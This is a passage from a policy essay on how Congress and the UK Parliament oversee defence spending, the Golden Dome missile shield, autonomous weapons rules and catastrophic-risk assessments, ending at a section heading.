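Funding defence through reconciliation also loses much of the detail. A normal appropriations act comes with an explanatory statement that ties the money to individual budget lines. The 2025 reconciliation law provided about $152 billion for defence, some for specific weapons and some for broad purposes. According to the Congressional Research Service, it came with no committee report or statement linking its provisions to those lines. The Pentagon later reported how it had allocated the money. By then, a committee that disagreed could complain or try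 to change the law, but its best opportunity to block the spending had passed.

The bypass is partial. The Pentagon's 2027 documents listed the reconciliation request for individual programmes next to the base request, so members could see the $53.6 billion for DAWG and hold hearings on it. But a number in the Pentagon's request does not bind the Pentagon unless Congress adopts it. Senate rules also exclude provisions from reconciliation bills if their effect on the budget is incidental, which makes it harder to attach instructions to the money. A requirement to report test failures, for example, could easily be excluded.

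Jules Hurst, then the acting comptroller, said this route would give the Pentagon more freedom over when to commit the money. He also said that some of the increases were one-off and that technologies such as DAWG's were changing quickly. DAWG could have spent the $53.6 billion in two years, the usual limit for research appropriations, or taken up to five. The Pentagon planned to buy heavily at first and then slow down, so that factories would stay open without producing too many drones.

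Members of both parties objected. Ken Calvert, the Republican who chairs the House defence appropriations subcommittee, told Air Force officials to put their priorities in the base budget or in a supplemental request for war costs. Kaine worried that a majority would put more and more defence spending in bills that it could pass "without minority input".

The Senate Appropriations Committee made the most detailed criticism in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, published in November 2026. It complained that the administration had divided its request for the second year running and put core priorities into one-time money. Its best example was $43.4 billion to start multiyear contracts for munitions. The committee called it "at best, a contradiction in terms" to want companies to build factories for long-term orders while requesting the money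 from a source that might never be available again.

The appropriators also argued that the supposedly faster route had been slow. Almost a year after Congress passed the 2025 law, the Pentagon had committed only 50% of the money, a lower rate than for ordinary appropriations.

That comparison is less damaging than it sounds, because the Pentagon has until September 2029 to commit the 2025 money, and flexible timing was one reason for requesting it this way. Waiting for a better drone can be wise. But the figure weakens the argument that urgent programmes must skip normal review, since many of them evidently could have waited a few months for a committee to look at them. Reconciliation takes power away from the appropriators, which is a reason to check their figures, but the missing detail is still a problem.

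### Control and speed

Congress created the Commission on Planning, Programming, Budgeting, and Execution Reform, which has described the drawbacks of normal review. Its final report, *Defense Resourcing for the Future* (March 2024), proposed replacing the Pentagon's cycle with a system that would group money by military capability, combine many of the smaller budget lines, and let officials move more money between lines without asking Congress first. The report also called for the Pentagon to keep Congress better informed during the year.

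Suppose the Pentagon has one budget line for a reconnaissance drone and another for an attack drone. Partway through the year, soldiers find that an enemy can jam the reconnaissance drone. A rival company has one that still works, but money for it would have to come from the attack drone's line. If the sum is large enough, the Pentagon has to ask all four congressional defense committees for permission, and any of them can refuse or delay. If it waits for the next budget, the money may arrive after the enemy has changed its methods again. With a single budget line for small drones, officials could switch within weeks.

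The Pentagon's separate Drone Dominance programme, which uses money from the 2025 reconciliation law, has shown how fast buying can be. In February 2026 it invited 25 companies to compete at Fort Benning, where soldiers flew and scored their drones. Travis Metz, the programme's manager, told the Senate hearing that the winners would get orders for 30,000 small attack drones within days and deliver them over five months. Three more rounds would follow, each with harder tests.

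A traditional programme could take years to reach the same point, and the soldiers' scores are probably better evidence than a justification document. But according to Metz, soldiers would judge the drones on ease of use and lethality. A committee might also want to know how often a drone hits the wrong target, whether an enemy could take control of it and what the whole force would cost to maintain. Live trials could cover those things too, but somebody has to ask for that before the orders go out.

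The appropriators replied that the military mostly needs adequate money every year. They argued that companies invest when they expect steady orders, which one-time infusions and constant changes of plan do not provide. They also warned that multiyear contracts, which give companies certainty, can tie up so much of the budget that the Pentagon struggles to adapt. They noted a "modest improvement" in how promptly the administration had sent budget details, and added new reporting requirements to get those details sooner.

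Their case would be stronger if Congress passed its own bills on time. By their account, fiscal 2025 was the first year that the military ran entirely on temporary funding, and fiscal 2027 has begun the same way. The Pentagon can hardly rely on an annual process that Congress so often fails to complete. A drone programme loses more time when an unrelated dispute holds it up for half a year than when it has to answer a committee's questions.

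Under the commission's proposal for broader lines in annual bills, officials would still have to return every year to explain what they had bought, and the committees could cut the next year's money if the explanation was poor. Reconciliation, by contrast, can provide several years' money at once. Broader annual lines seem the better way to give the Pentagon flexibility, provided it promptly reports each switch it makes and why.

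Broad budget lines would suit some weapons better than others. Officials can drop a cheap drone that disappoints after a few thousand units, so a committee loses little by letting them choose between models. A battleship takes years to build and is very hard to abandon once started, so it needs its own line and an early debate about whether it is worth having. Control software for autonomous weapons is harder to classify. It may be quick to update, but a single fault could affect every drone that uses it. Hurst said DAWG was testing such "orchestration tools" with companies. Even in a broad drone budget, it would make sense to give that software its own line and to make funding for each stage depend on test results that the committees have seen.

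## What can defence committees see of the weapons they fund?

A committee can't make funding depend on test results until it has those results. Its staff may be unable to understand a weapon's documents, or the Pentagon may not hand them over. In either case, the committee votes on funding without knowing whether the weapon works. Hiring an engineer would solve the staff's problem, but it wouldn't make the Pentagon release the documents.

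### Classified annexes and special access programmes

The annual defence bills have classified annexes, which set out funding and instructions for secret programmes. Members of Congress can generally read them in secure rooms. Their staff need security clearances, but members don't because they are elected. House members must, however, sign an oath of secrecy.

For its most sensitive work, the Pentagon uses special access programmes, which add restrictions to the ordinary levels of secrecy. Even people with top-secret clearance can see a programme only if they are on its access list. The defence secretary must still report on these programmes to the defence committees by March 1 each year, according to OpenJurist's *10 USC 119*. The report gives the total amount requested and, for each programme in the budget, a brief description, the main milestones and the cost so far. The secretary can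 leave out details whose disclosure would harm national security, and only the chair and senior minority member of each committee then receive them.

The committees should therefore know that every such programme exists. But they can't learn from a brief description and a list of milestones whether a sensor can distinguish a warhead from a decoy. Few people could find out, because access goes mainly to selected committee staff. For the most restricted programmes, a committee's two leaders may be able to discuss what they heard with only one or two aides. Since 2021 each senator has been able to have one personal aide cleared for the most sensitive intelligence, but that clearance alone doesn't admit the aide to special access programmes.

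Members may not show secret papers to a university physicist who has no clearance, and even a cleared expert needs a reason to see them that the responsible agency accepts. The department asking for the money therefore helps decide who may check its claims. Many of the experts who already qualify work for the Pentagon, its laboratories or its contractors. In the 1980s OTA avoided this problem in its missile-defence studies by using analysts who already held the necessary clearances. GAO has cleared staff today, but they too need access to the particular programme.

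A member of Congress can still ask outsiders a question that contains no secrets, such as how many interceptors it would take to stop ten missiles. The answer is useful only if Congress knows how many missiles the weapon is meant to stop.

### Golden Dome

President Trump ordered work on a national missile shield, now called Golden Dome, in January 2025. It would use satellites and interceptors, some of them in orbit, against ballistic, hypersonic and cruise missiles. In May 2025 Trump said its overall design had been "officially selected". He said the system would cost $175 billion, be ready within three years and protect the country "close to 100 percent", according to Roll Call's *Defense panels still not clear on Golden Dome’s attributes*.

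Congress provided the first money for Golden Dome that July, through reconciliation. Appropriators put the sum at $23 billion, while Roll Call counted nearly $25 billion. The law set out only broad purposes, such as $7.2 billion for "space-based sensors", and came without the usual budget documents. In Federal News Network's *Golden Dome got $23 billion, but lawmakers still don’t know*, Greg Williams of the Project On Government Oversight said Congress was partly to blame because reconciliation doesn't require the executive to submit those documents.

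The committees soon complained. The Republican-led House Appropriations Committee reported that members did not know "what exactly it entails" and so could not judge whether the system was "feasible and affordable". In December an aide to the House Armed Services Committee told Roll Call that lawmakers "have zero on the cost". Angus King, the senior minority member of the Senate subcommittee that oversees missile defence, wanted to know, "just for starters", what technology the Pentagon would deploy and which parts of the country it would protect. The 2026 defence authorisation act, which Trump signed that month, required an annual report answering a dozen questions about the programme.

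In January 2026 the House and Senate appropriators complained, in text published alongside the 2026 defence spending bill, that they still had no master deployment schedule, no cost or performance measures and no final architecture. They wrote that they were "unable to effectively assess resources available to specific program elements" or to oversee the work planned for that year.

These committees clearly knew what to ask for. The list reads like one an experienced programme manager would write, and having more engineers on the staff would not have produced the missing schedule. But the appropriators also said they supported Golden Dome's aims, and their bill contained billions for related programmes. They objected to the missing information but did not make the funding conditional on receiving it.

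Instead they added reporting duties, which Defense One's *Where's all that Golden Dome money going?* describes. The bill, which later became law, gave the defence secretary and General Michael Guetlein, the programme's director, two months to explain how they planned to spend the money through 2027. It also required Guetlein to update the defence committees every quarter and the Pentagon to submit a separate volume of budget justification each year from fiscal 2028. The reports had to be unclassified, though they could have a classified annex. This may be the most useful condition, since a committee can show an unclassified report to any expert.

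Some of the information may not have existed yet. Pentagon leaders received their first official briefing on the architecture in September 2025, four months after Trump said it had been selected, and in December they were still reviewing the plan to build it. The House aide thought the programme was more a set of options than a plan. Elaine McCusker of the American Enterprise Institute told Federal News Network that Congress often asks for extra detail on complicated programmes. She also blamed Congress's late budgets for some of the delay, and thought Congress should accept "some risk in providing funds" before it had all the information it wanted. Accepting that risk is reasonable for early research but harder to defend for $23 billion provided all at once, when Congress could have released the money in stages as the plan took shape.

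### The case for secrecy

The Pentagon defends its secrecy about Golden Dome by saying that other countries want to exploit what they learn about the programme. Guetlein said in May 2026 that the programme had released little information publicly "because the intelligence threat is so high". The argument has some merit, since an enemy that knows how many interceptors protect a region can work out how many missiles it would need to overwhelm them.

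But the United States has disclosed this kind of information before. The Pentagon does not hide that its existing system in Alaska and California has 44 interceptors, and Roll Call found that officials had revealed the broad outlines of missile-defence programmes since at least the Reagan administration. The Pentagon was also inconsistent: it refused to say whether interceptors would be on land, at sea or in space, yet a public contract notice gave figures for the speed of the space-based ones, their time to intercept and the altitude at which they would have to hit a missile. Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation, which studies space policy, called the programme "weirdly classified" in Defense One.

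Plans withheld from the public can still be shown to members of Congress who are entitled to see them, and some of those members thought they had seen enough. Deb Fischer, the Republican who chairs the Senate subcommittee on missile defence, said in December 2025 that she was "comfortable with the information I have received". Mike Rogers, chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, had received a more detailed briefing that autumn and was "starting to get a better idea" of Golden Dome. Betty McCollum, the senior Democrat on the House defence appropriations subcommittee, said after a briefing on December 17 that the system was no longer a concept but "plans".

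Party loyalty probably explains part of the split, since the satisfied members were mostly Republicans, but it doesn't explain why committees with Republican majorities complained in their reports. Members may also have meant different things by "enough". A briefing can give a subcommittee chair a good sense of a programme's direction without giving staff the figures they need to check a budget line. Fischer herself has since urged the programme's backers to win more support by giving Congress information, according to Defense Daily's *Fischer Says Golden Dome Boosters Need To Increase Capitol Hill Support*.

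### Two prices for one shield

Senator Jeff Merkley, a Democrat, got independent expertise without secret documents. He asked the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares budget analyses for Congress, to estimate the cost of a shield with the capabilities in Trump's original order.

In May 2026 the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated that developing, deploying and operating Golden Dome for 20 years would cost about $1.2 trillion in 2026 dollars. Acquisition would account for just over $1 trillion of that, and space-based interceptors for about 70% of the acquisition cost. The system CBO modelled had 7,800 of these interceptors but could engage only 10 targets at once, according to The War Zone's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*. It would need so many because satellites in low orbits keep moving around the Earth, and only a few are close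 enough to any one launch site at a given moment.

The administration's figure was $185 billion, up from the $175 billion Trump had announced. It is Guetlein's estimate for the architecture the Pentagon plans to build, the details of which are not public. The two figures therefore describe different systems, and perhaps different periods. CBO warned that outsiders could not estimate the real system's long-term cost without knowing what the Pentagon would deploy and in what quantities.

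Guetlein replied, "They're not estimating what we're building." A month earlier he had told lawmakers that outside groups took the cost of an older system and multiplied it, according to Michigan Public's *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026). Guetlein may be right that the Pentagon has a cheaper design, but Congress can't tell from the price whether it is cheaper because the technology has improved or because the shield would stop fewer missiles.

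In a June letter to the defence secretary, nine Democratic members of Congress and the independent Bernie Sanders accepted that the Pentagon might withhold design details and the performance of particular systems, but not the whole architecture (Office of Rep. Beyer, 2026). They asked how many missiles Golden Dome was meant to intercept, what it would cost over 20 years and how the Pentagon would test it on such a short schedule. CBO had found that Russia or China could overwhelm even the $1.2 trillion system with a full-scale attack. Five times as many space interceptors would raise the cost of that part of the system alone to about $3 trillion.

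CBO had the expertise to estimate the cost of what the president had promised and to give Congress good reason to doubt the promise. But without access to the details of the programme Congress was funding, it couldn't estimate what that programme would cost.

### Golden Dome's position now

The Pentagon had told Congress little about Golden Dome, and in 2025 it forbade officials to talk about the programme. By August 2026 Guetlein was warning that there would be no Golden Dome unless Congress made its funding a priority (Novelly, 2026, *‘There is no Golden Dome’ unless Congress prioritizes funding, general warns*). The Pentagon had largely caused this problem itself by putting only about $400 million of its $17.5 billion request for fiscal 2027 in the regular budget and leaving the rest to a reconciliation bill that Congress has not passed.

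Senate appropriators proposed a partial remedy in November. Their bill would add $9.4 billion to the regular budget and move Golden Dome's money into two existing budget lines, according to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026). They also wanted an independent cost estimate within 90 days of the bill becoming law, noting that CBO's total was far from the figures the programme office had given them. So by then the committee had some Pentagon figures but did not trust them enough to rely on them alone, though it was willing to provide the $9.4 billion before the independent estimate arrived.

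That same week Marcia Holmes, the programme's deputy director, said temporary government funding was no concern because Golden Dome was already working with the 2025 money. "We have 100% of our funding obligated," she said, meaning the Pentagon had committed all of it. A week later the White House asked Congress to include $5 billion for Golden Dome in the next temporary funding bill, saying the programme could not otherwise continue the production it had started (Smith 2026, *White House Requests Billions for NASA, Golden Dome in Next CR*).

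If Holmes was right, the first $23 billion is now under contract. The reports that Congress demanded can influence later decisions, but they came too late to shape most of those contracts. The Pentagon hopes to have a first version working by the summer of 2028 and to finish in 2035. Holmes said the command and control system had "passed with flying colors" in several tests, but DefenseScoop noted that details of the tests were hard to find.

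### Rules for autonomous weapons

Secrecy was much less of an obstacle when senators examined how the military may use AI weapons, because the main rule is public. Pentagon Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and updated in January 2023, covers weapons that can choose and attack targets without further human intervention. It allows these weapons as long as commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and it requires senior officials to review some of them. The directive doesn't clearly define which levels are appropriate.

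At a Senate subcommittee hearing on May 19, 2026, Republican Joni Ernst questioned whether this was still enough. She pointed to the request of about $55 billion for DAWG and said that policy had to grow with the weapons. Army Times reported her concern that the military was combining AI targeting with autonomous munitions at a pace the directive "was not designed to contemplate".

Part of the problem is that a rule covering only the moment of firing could leave out most of the decision. A person may formally approve every strike, but if AI software has found the targets, ranked them and recommended a weapon, that person may have little time or information with which to disagree.

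Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, agreed that the policy "absolutely needs updating", citing new capabilities, foreign threats and lessons from the war with Iran. He said different uses of autonomy, such as clearing mines or intercepting a hypersonic missile from space, carried different risks, and he expected the rules to change more often than before. Elissa Slotkin, a Democrat, thought Congress should set the limits because she did not want a private company to do so.

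If Michael is right about how often the rules will need to change, that is an argument for leaving them in a directive, which the Pentagon can revise quickly, though it can also weaken them quickly. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. The Pentagon then took coercive action against the AI company Anthropic, which refused to drop safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance within the United States. On June 5 Trump signed a memorandum that, among other things, required the Pentagon to rewrite Directive 3000.09, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026).

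Five days later the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the 2027 defence authorisation bill that would put much of the directive into law. Most of the text came from the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), which two Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, had introduced that week. The committee's Republican majority accepted it as part of the basic bill.

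The Senate draft was an attempt to specify what human judgment requires in practice. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and shut it down. The weapon would need a fail-safe for manual control and would have to keep records of the data and logic it used to select targets. The draft would also write the directive's review process into law, with standards for testing. It would ban the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but not its use in nuclear targeting, which a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would have prohibited. It would also ban using the technology to monitor, track, profile or target people in the United States, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026).

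Two of the Senate's ideas would affect what Congress can see. One is a register of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, like the records that airlines keep. It could reveal a fault in control software before the fault spreads through a large drone force, but the committees would need to be able to read it. The other would have the Pentagon's operational testing office check that AI weapons work in realistic conditions against an enemy that adapts. The administration had asked to cut that office's budget by two-thirds.

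The House draft set fewer requirements and left more to the Pentagon, which it directed to update its directive and consider many of the same issues. But it came closer to Ernst's concern about targeting by calling for guidelines on AI that would "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force, including software that develops targets or recommends an attack, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

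Experts quoted by Small Wars Journal (2026) thought the Senate's approach was a step forward but doubted that it would be enough. One said human oversight had to be "meaningful rather than ceremonial". Jovana Davidovic, who studies military ethics at the University of Iowa, argued that the more autonomous a weapon is, the more its developers' decisions determine what it does. A committee that asks only whether a human pressed the button would therefore miss important decisions, such as what data the developers used and which failures they chose to tolerate.

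The provisions in either draft will bind the Pentagon only if they survive in the version that becomes law. But the 2026 act already requires the Pentagon to set up a committee of senior officials on advanced AI and to develop a standard way to assess the AI models it uses, according to the Institute for Law & AI.

### Britain

British MPs have much less control over defence spending than members of Congress do. Only the government can propose it. MPs can vote to reduce a department's annual request, called an estimate, but they can't increase it or move money from one weapon to another. In practice the Commons approves what the government asks for, and has not rejected an estimate for about a century. The Commons Defence Committee questions ministers and officials and publishes reports to which the government replies, but it does not write or amend the budget.

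The British defence estimate groups spending into broad categories, with far less detail than the thousands of pages of justification that the Pentagon sends Congress. For years MPs got more detail from the Ministry of Defence's Equipment Plan, a ten-year forecast of what weapons and their support would cost. The National Audit Office, which audits the government for Parliament, checked the plan and in December 2023 found a gap of £16.9 billion between forecast costs and the budget. The ministry published no plan in 2024, while a new government reviewed defence policy. A replacement, the Defence Investment Plan, missed its deadline of autumn 2025. MPs could see that defence spending was rising but had no up-to-date public list of the weapons it would buy.

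The Defence Committee can hear secret evidence in private, but ministers largely decide what to share. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee has stronger legal rights to secret material, but it oversees the intelligence agencies and military intelligence, not the weapons programmes.

*Proceed with Caution*, a December 2023 report by a temporary House of Lords committee on AI weapons, concluded that Parliament's oversight depended on getting enough information early enough to anticipate problems. It said the government should therefore give Parliament the information and debating time it needed, and should not use secrecy to avoid accountability. The committee accepted that some details were sensitive but pointed out that Parliament already had ways of handling them. It also asked the government to adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons, without which Parliament can hardly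 check whether ministers are following their own policy. In the United States, Senator Mark Kelly's bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, defines such weapons in a single sentence.

In its reply of February 2024, the government declined to adopt a definition. It repeated that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing them, an assurance that is difficult to test when the term has no agreed meaning. The reply also gave Parliament no new right to see or approve such weapons.

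In November 2024 the ministry published detailed rules on making military AI dependable, which include making senior officers responsible for its ethical use. Two months later the Commons Defence Committee reported a gap between the ministry's ambitions for AI and the skills and infrastructure it had to carry them out. The government's defence review of June 2025 then called for much wider use of autonomous systems. Outsiders can at least read the 2024 rules and compare them with what the ministry does. But, like Directive 3000.09, they are internal rules, and the ministry can change them without a vote in Parliament.

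## Who examines catastrophic risks as a whole?

The defence committees can compare a missile shield with a battleship because both appear in the same bill. No one in Congress has to compare the shield with vaccine stockpiles or the screening of DNA orders, even though all three compete for the same money. The two appropriations committees come closest to making this comparison, but their subcommittees split pandemic funding across several bills.

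Separate reviews also undervalue remedies that work against several threats. Suppose a food reserve costs $100 million and would prevent, on average, $40 million of losses from each of three dangers that could ruin harvests: nuclear war, a huge volcanic eruption and an asteroid impact. A committee that looked at only one of these dangers would reject the reserve, but a committee that looked at all three would buy it, because the benefits total $120 million.

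Threats can also share causes. AI could make both pandemics and cyberattacks more likely, so a committee that studies only one of them will underestimate the benefits of safer AI. Measures that reduce one risk can increase another. Laboratories need dangerous pathogens to develop some vaccines, but every extra laboratory that handles them is another place where an accident can happen.

### The American assessment

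Congress tried to have catastrophic risks examined as a whole in December 2022, when it passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act as part of a defence authorisation law. According to *Global Existential Risks* (Pielke, 2024), the Act covers events "consequential enough to significantly harm or set back human civilization" across the world. It also covers existential risk, meaning the potential for human extinction.

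The Act gave most of the work to the executive branch. The homeland security secretary and the head of FEMA, the federal disaster agency, had to coordinate an assessment of these risks over the next 30 years and present it to Congress. They also had to work with 16 agencies on a plan for reducing the risks, and produce a strategy for managing them. Congress only had to receive the results. No committee had to hold a hearing on them or change a budget.

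The department and FEMA assigned the assessment to a research centre that RAND, a nonprofit, runs for the government. The resulting report, *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), came out in late October 2024 and covers six hazards.

| Hazard | Likelihood | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Deeply uncertain, and dependent on human decisions | Few data and little rigorous modelling |
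| Asteroids and comets | Damage the size of a city about once a century, global devastation about once in 10 million years | Geological records and observations of nearby objects |
| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century range from negligible to more than 80% | Good on direct effects, weaker on indirect ones |
| Climate change | Warming of 2°C likely, more than 4°C under 1% | Good for temperatures in the near term, weaker for later decades and tipping points |
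| Pandemics | Rising for natural outbreaks | Strong for natural outbreaks, weak for laboratory accidents and engineered pathogens |
| Supervolcanoes | About once in 15,000 years | Clear proof that they happen, but little understanding of when and where |

Some of these risks can be compared with simple arithmetic. In any given year, a supervolcano eruption is more than 600 times as likely as a very large asteroid impact. But how much to spend on each risk also depends on what can be done about it. With enough warning, engineers might be able to deflect an asteroid, while Willis and colleagues found no credible way to prevent an eruption. A government could sensibly spend more on finding asteroids and still prepare warnings, evacuations and food supplies for an eruption.

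The same method fails for the dangers that people create. A legislator can't set a budget from an estimate of the chance of nuclear war that runs from almost nothing to more than 80%. The RAND team therefore decided not to focus on probabilities. It gave likelihoods where it could, but also compared how severe the consequences might be, how good the evidence was and whether the risk was likely to change within ten years. One chart plots the hazards by the quality of the evidence and how far the damage would spread. The positions are qualitative judgements, but the chart usefully separates natural pandemics from deliberate ones, and AI's effect on existing dangers from the danger of an "unaligned" general AI, whose goals conflict with people's.

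The team concluded that global catastrophic risk had been rising and would probably keep rising over the next decade. The risk from volcanoes and asteroids should stay level or fall, but human activity was increasing the other four risks. The team could not say with confidence how much the risk from AI was changing, but it thought AI could make nuclear war, pandemics and climate change more dangerous. AI could also destabilise governments, economies and infrastructure, or leave people without control over their future.

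The assessment is now two years old. AI has improved a great deal since then, and there is more evidence about some of its dangers, such as the tests of biological knowledge in the 2026 safety report. The assessment also has a gap that still matters. It lists ways to make AI disasters less likely, including human oversight of high-risk decisions and the ability to withdraw a faulty system, but it treats response and recovery as "not applicable" because nobody knew what form a disaster would take. That seems too pessimistic for at least one case, because if a terrorist used AI to design a pathogen, hospitals would need much the same things as in any other severe pandemic.

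The most useful part for a legislature may be how the recommendations depend on the evidence. The team wanted governments to write plans where the evidence is adequate, fund research where it is limited, and make adaptable plans where research can't settle the question. A committee could use this to decide what to ask an agency for. FEMA ought to be able to produce a plan for a volcanic eruption. For an engineered pathogen, it would be more reasonable to ask what research is under way and whether the plan would still work if the disease spread faster than expected.

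The assessment's summary doesn't rank the six hazards or divide a budget among them, which leaves the hardest part to politicians. Because each hazard has its own chapter, a science committee could read about asteroids and an armed services committee about nuclear war without anyone being responsible for comparing the two.

### The House of Lords inquiry

In Britain, Parliament itself carried out such a review. In October 2020 the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber, appointed a temporary committee to examine how the government assessed and planned for risks. Its 12 members included Lord Rees, an astronomer who has written about threats to civilisation, and Lord Robertson, a former head of NATO. They questioned 85 witnesses in 29 sessions and received 99 written submissions. The government also let them read a restricted version of its National Security Risk Assessment. The committee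 published its report, *Preparing for Extreme Risks*, in December 2021.

The national assessment scored each risk by likelihood and impact, using what officials considered a reasonable worst case. A shorter version, the National Risk Register, was public. Each risk had one lead department.

Covid-19 had just shown what could go wrong with this system. For a decade the government had ranked a pandemic among its highest risks, but officials mainly expected influenza. The 2017 register suggested that a new infectious disease other than influenza might kill up to 100 people. Lord Arbuthnot, who chaired the committee, told the House of Lords in January 2023 that about 211,000 people had died. That was about 2,000 times the register's upper estimate, even though an official had told the committee that other governments regarded the British assessment as a "gold standard".

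The committee found that the process was biased against unlikely but severe risks. Part of the problem was that the assessment looked only about two years ahead. A disaster with a 1% chance of happening each year has a 2% chance of happening within two years but a 14% chance within 15, so the shorter period makes it look less urgent.

Politicians have the same problem. David Spiegelhalter, a statistician, and Alexandra Freeman, who works on risk communication, told the committee that any one major risk was unlikely to happen during a government's term, so "no government is incentivised to prepare for them". If a government prepares for a disaster that doesn't happen, voters may think it wasted money.

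Several witnesses also blamed the Treasury. Its rules convert future benefits into today's money, which makes distant benefits look smaller. At the standard rate of 3.5% a year, £100 of damage avoided in 30 years is worth about £36 now. Oliver Letwin, a former minister who had worked on national resilience, thought this method did not suit spending that resembles insurance. But the committee cited research that found the benefits of reducing disaster risk are, on average, about four times the costs. If that's right, many projects should pass the Treasury's test anyway. The bigger obstacle may be that the money has to come from services people use today.

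Secrecy made the assessment harder to correct. Some scientists responsible for checking the government's work on natural hazards didn't have the clearance to review all of it. After reading the restricted version, the committee thought much of it should be public.

This is good evidence about the process, since the committee saw the document and questioned the people who produced it. It is weaker evidence that a better process would have improved preparation, because Britain was unprepared for a pandemic even though one was already near the top of the list.

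The committee wanted an independent Office for Preparedness and Resilience under a new Government Chief Risk Officer. The office would set standards, audit departments and publish its own analysis. Some witnesses preferred a minister for resilience, but Letwin said no such minister would have the rank to make the prime minister and the chancellor spend money on "something that is not happening". An independent office couldn't make them spend the money either, but it could embarrass them every year by publishing its analysis.

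The committee also proposed that both Houses of Parliament debate the national assessment every year and that ministers present the office's audits to them. A new joint committee would examine risk planning, with access to the full assessment. The assessment would look five years ahead, and for unlikely, slow-building and especially serious risks it would also look 15 years ahead.

### What the government accepted

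The government's reply in March 2022 was supportive but often noncommittal. The Cabinet Office's *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022) accepted nine of the 30 recommendations, agreed "with the principle" of 18, rejected two and left one to another review.

The new office and the chief risk officer were among the 18. The government would consider them further after two other inquiries, one of them into Covid-19. It worried that a new body might weaken the accountability of the people already responsible for each risk. The concern is fair, because a health department that knows someone else is auditing its pandemic plans may check them less carefully itself. But the committee wanted the office to inspect the departments' work as auditors inspect a company's accounts, and companies don't usually give up auditing because their accountants might become less careful.

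The government accepted the yearly debate, promised a new biological security strategy, and said it had already set up a ministerial group to replace the one disbanded in July 2019, about six months before the pandemic. One of the two recommendations it rejected would have required operators of critical infrastructure to publish audited plans for keeping services running, and encouraged the energy regulator to collect reports of near misses. The government said departments already worked closely with operators and that publishing the plans could create security risks.

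The Cabinet Office agreed to look up to five years ahead for some risks, but not for many malicious ones, where it thought the uncertainty became "unacceptably high" beyond two years. A deliberately released pathogen therefore gets the shorter horizon. It is hard to predict what a terrorist group will want in four years, but easier to track the falling price of DNA synthesis or how much AI models can help a novice. A longer assessment could concentrate on those trends.

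The government said it would welcome scrutiny from any new joint committee. Creating one was up to the two Houses, so Parliament could have started this part of the plan without waiting for ministers to reorganise the government.

### Britain's second inquiry

A member noted in the House of Lords' *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate* (2023) that by January 2023 the government had created the post of head of resilience, with a dedicated directorate. The member asked whether ministers had considered a statutory body like the Climate Change Committee, which advises on emissions and reports to Parliament on progress.

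In evidence published by the UK Parliament, a witness used the example of a new pathogen to explain why the lack of a chief risk officer mattered. The witness said the people responsible for the risk should answer to someone powerful outside their department, and independent experts accountable to Parliament should check both. Without this arrangement, Parliament couldn't be confident that anyone would carry out the plans or pay for them.

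The government's 2025 resilience action plan kept the system of lead departments, which makes it clear which minister is accountable. The system works less well for a threat such as an AI-designed pathogen, where the technology department deals with the developers, the health department with the outbreak and the Home Office with the terrorists.

On January 27, 2026, the House of Lords began again by appointing a National Resilience Committee, which has until November 30 to report, according to Hazards Forum (2026), an engineering safety group that sent the committee evidence. The committee's chair, Baroness Coussins, wrote in PoliticsHome that the official Covid-19 inquiry had called Britain's emergency planning structures "labyrinthine in their complexity". She also cited a survey in which most adults expected more emergencies over the next decade but felt poorly prepared for them.

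*Are we ready?*, a House of Lords committee report published on November 16, 2026, found that most plans dealt with a single emergency, such as a power cut or a cyberattack, and neglected emergencies that happen together or trigger each other. Britain had dozens of committees, strategies and plans with "resilience" in the title, but most were unconnected. The committee's predecessor had also criticised the government in 2021 for preparing for each risk in isolation.

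A review of several risks together can find weaknesses they have in common, such as Britain's supply of antibiotics. Britain imports 80% of the active ingredient for its penicillin antibiotics from China, and its last antibiotic factory closed in 2025. A health review might treat this as a medical supply problem, and a defence review might not mention it. But a war, a pandemic or a trade dispute could each cut off these drugs, so a domestic factory or a larger stockpile is more valuable than it would seem from looking at any one of those risks alone.

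The 2026 committee preferred the kind of remedy Letwin had warned against. The House of Lords' *Are we ready?* recommends a Cabinet minister responsible only for resilience, a senior official as Chief Resilience Officer, and a yearly statement to Parliament by the prime minister. UK Parliament's *Government must act urgently to prepare UK for growing risks* (2026) adds a single national strategy with measurable objectives. In a blog post also titled *Are we ready?*, the consultant Williams (2026) says the committee also wanted the national assessment and the government's emergency exercises to include risks that interact.

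A Cabinet minister could settle arguments between departments, which an outside auditor can't do. But Parliament would mostly learn about the minister's performance from the minister and the prime minister. The independent office of 2021 was the better idea for a legislature that wants to check the work. The two could also coexist, with the minister in charge and the office reporting to Parliament on the results.

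The committee was harsher about the government's legislative programme, which it said "is not keeping pace" with the problems the committee identified (quoted in Martin, 2026, *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*). Ministers normally reply to Lords committees within two months, so their answer is due in mid-January 2027.

Parliament also struggles with continuity. None of the 12 members of the 2026 committee had sat on the 2021 one, and the two reports list entirely different staff. Temporary committees bring in fresh people, but they disband after reporting. The second committee had three staff and nine months, and it had to learn much of the subject from scratch. A permanent committee could have spent the intervening years asking what had happened to the 18 recommendations that the government liked in principle. In the House of Lords debate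 on the *Defence Readiness Bill* in July 2026, a member was still calling for annual reports to Parliament and for committees in both Houses to follow the country's preparations.

### One list or general resilience?

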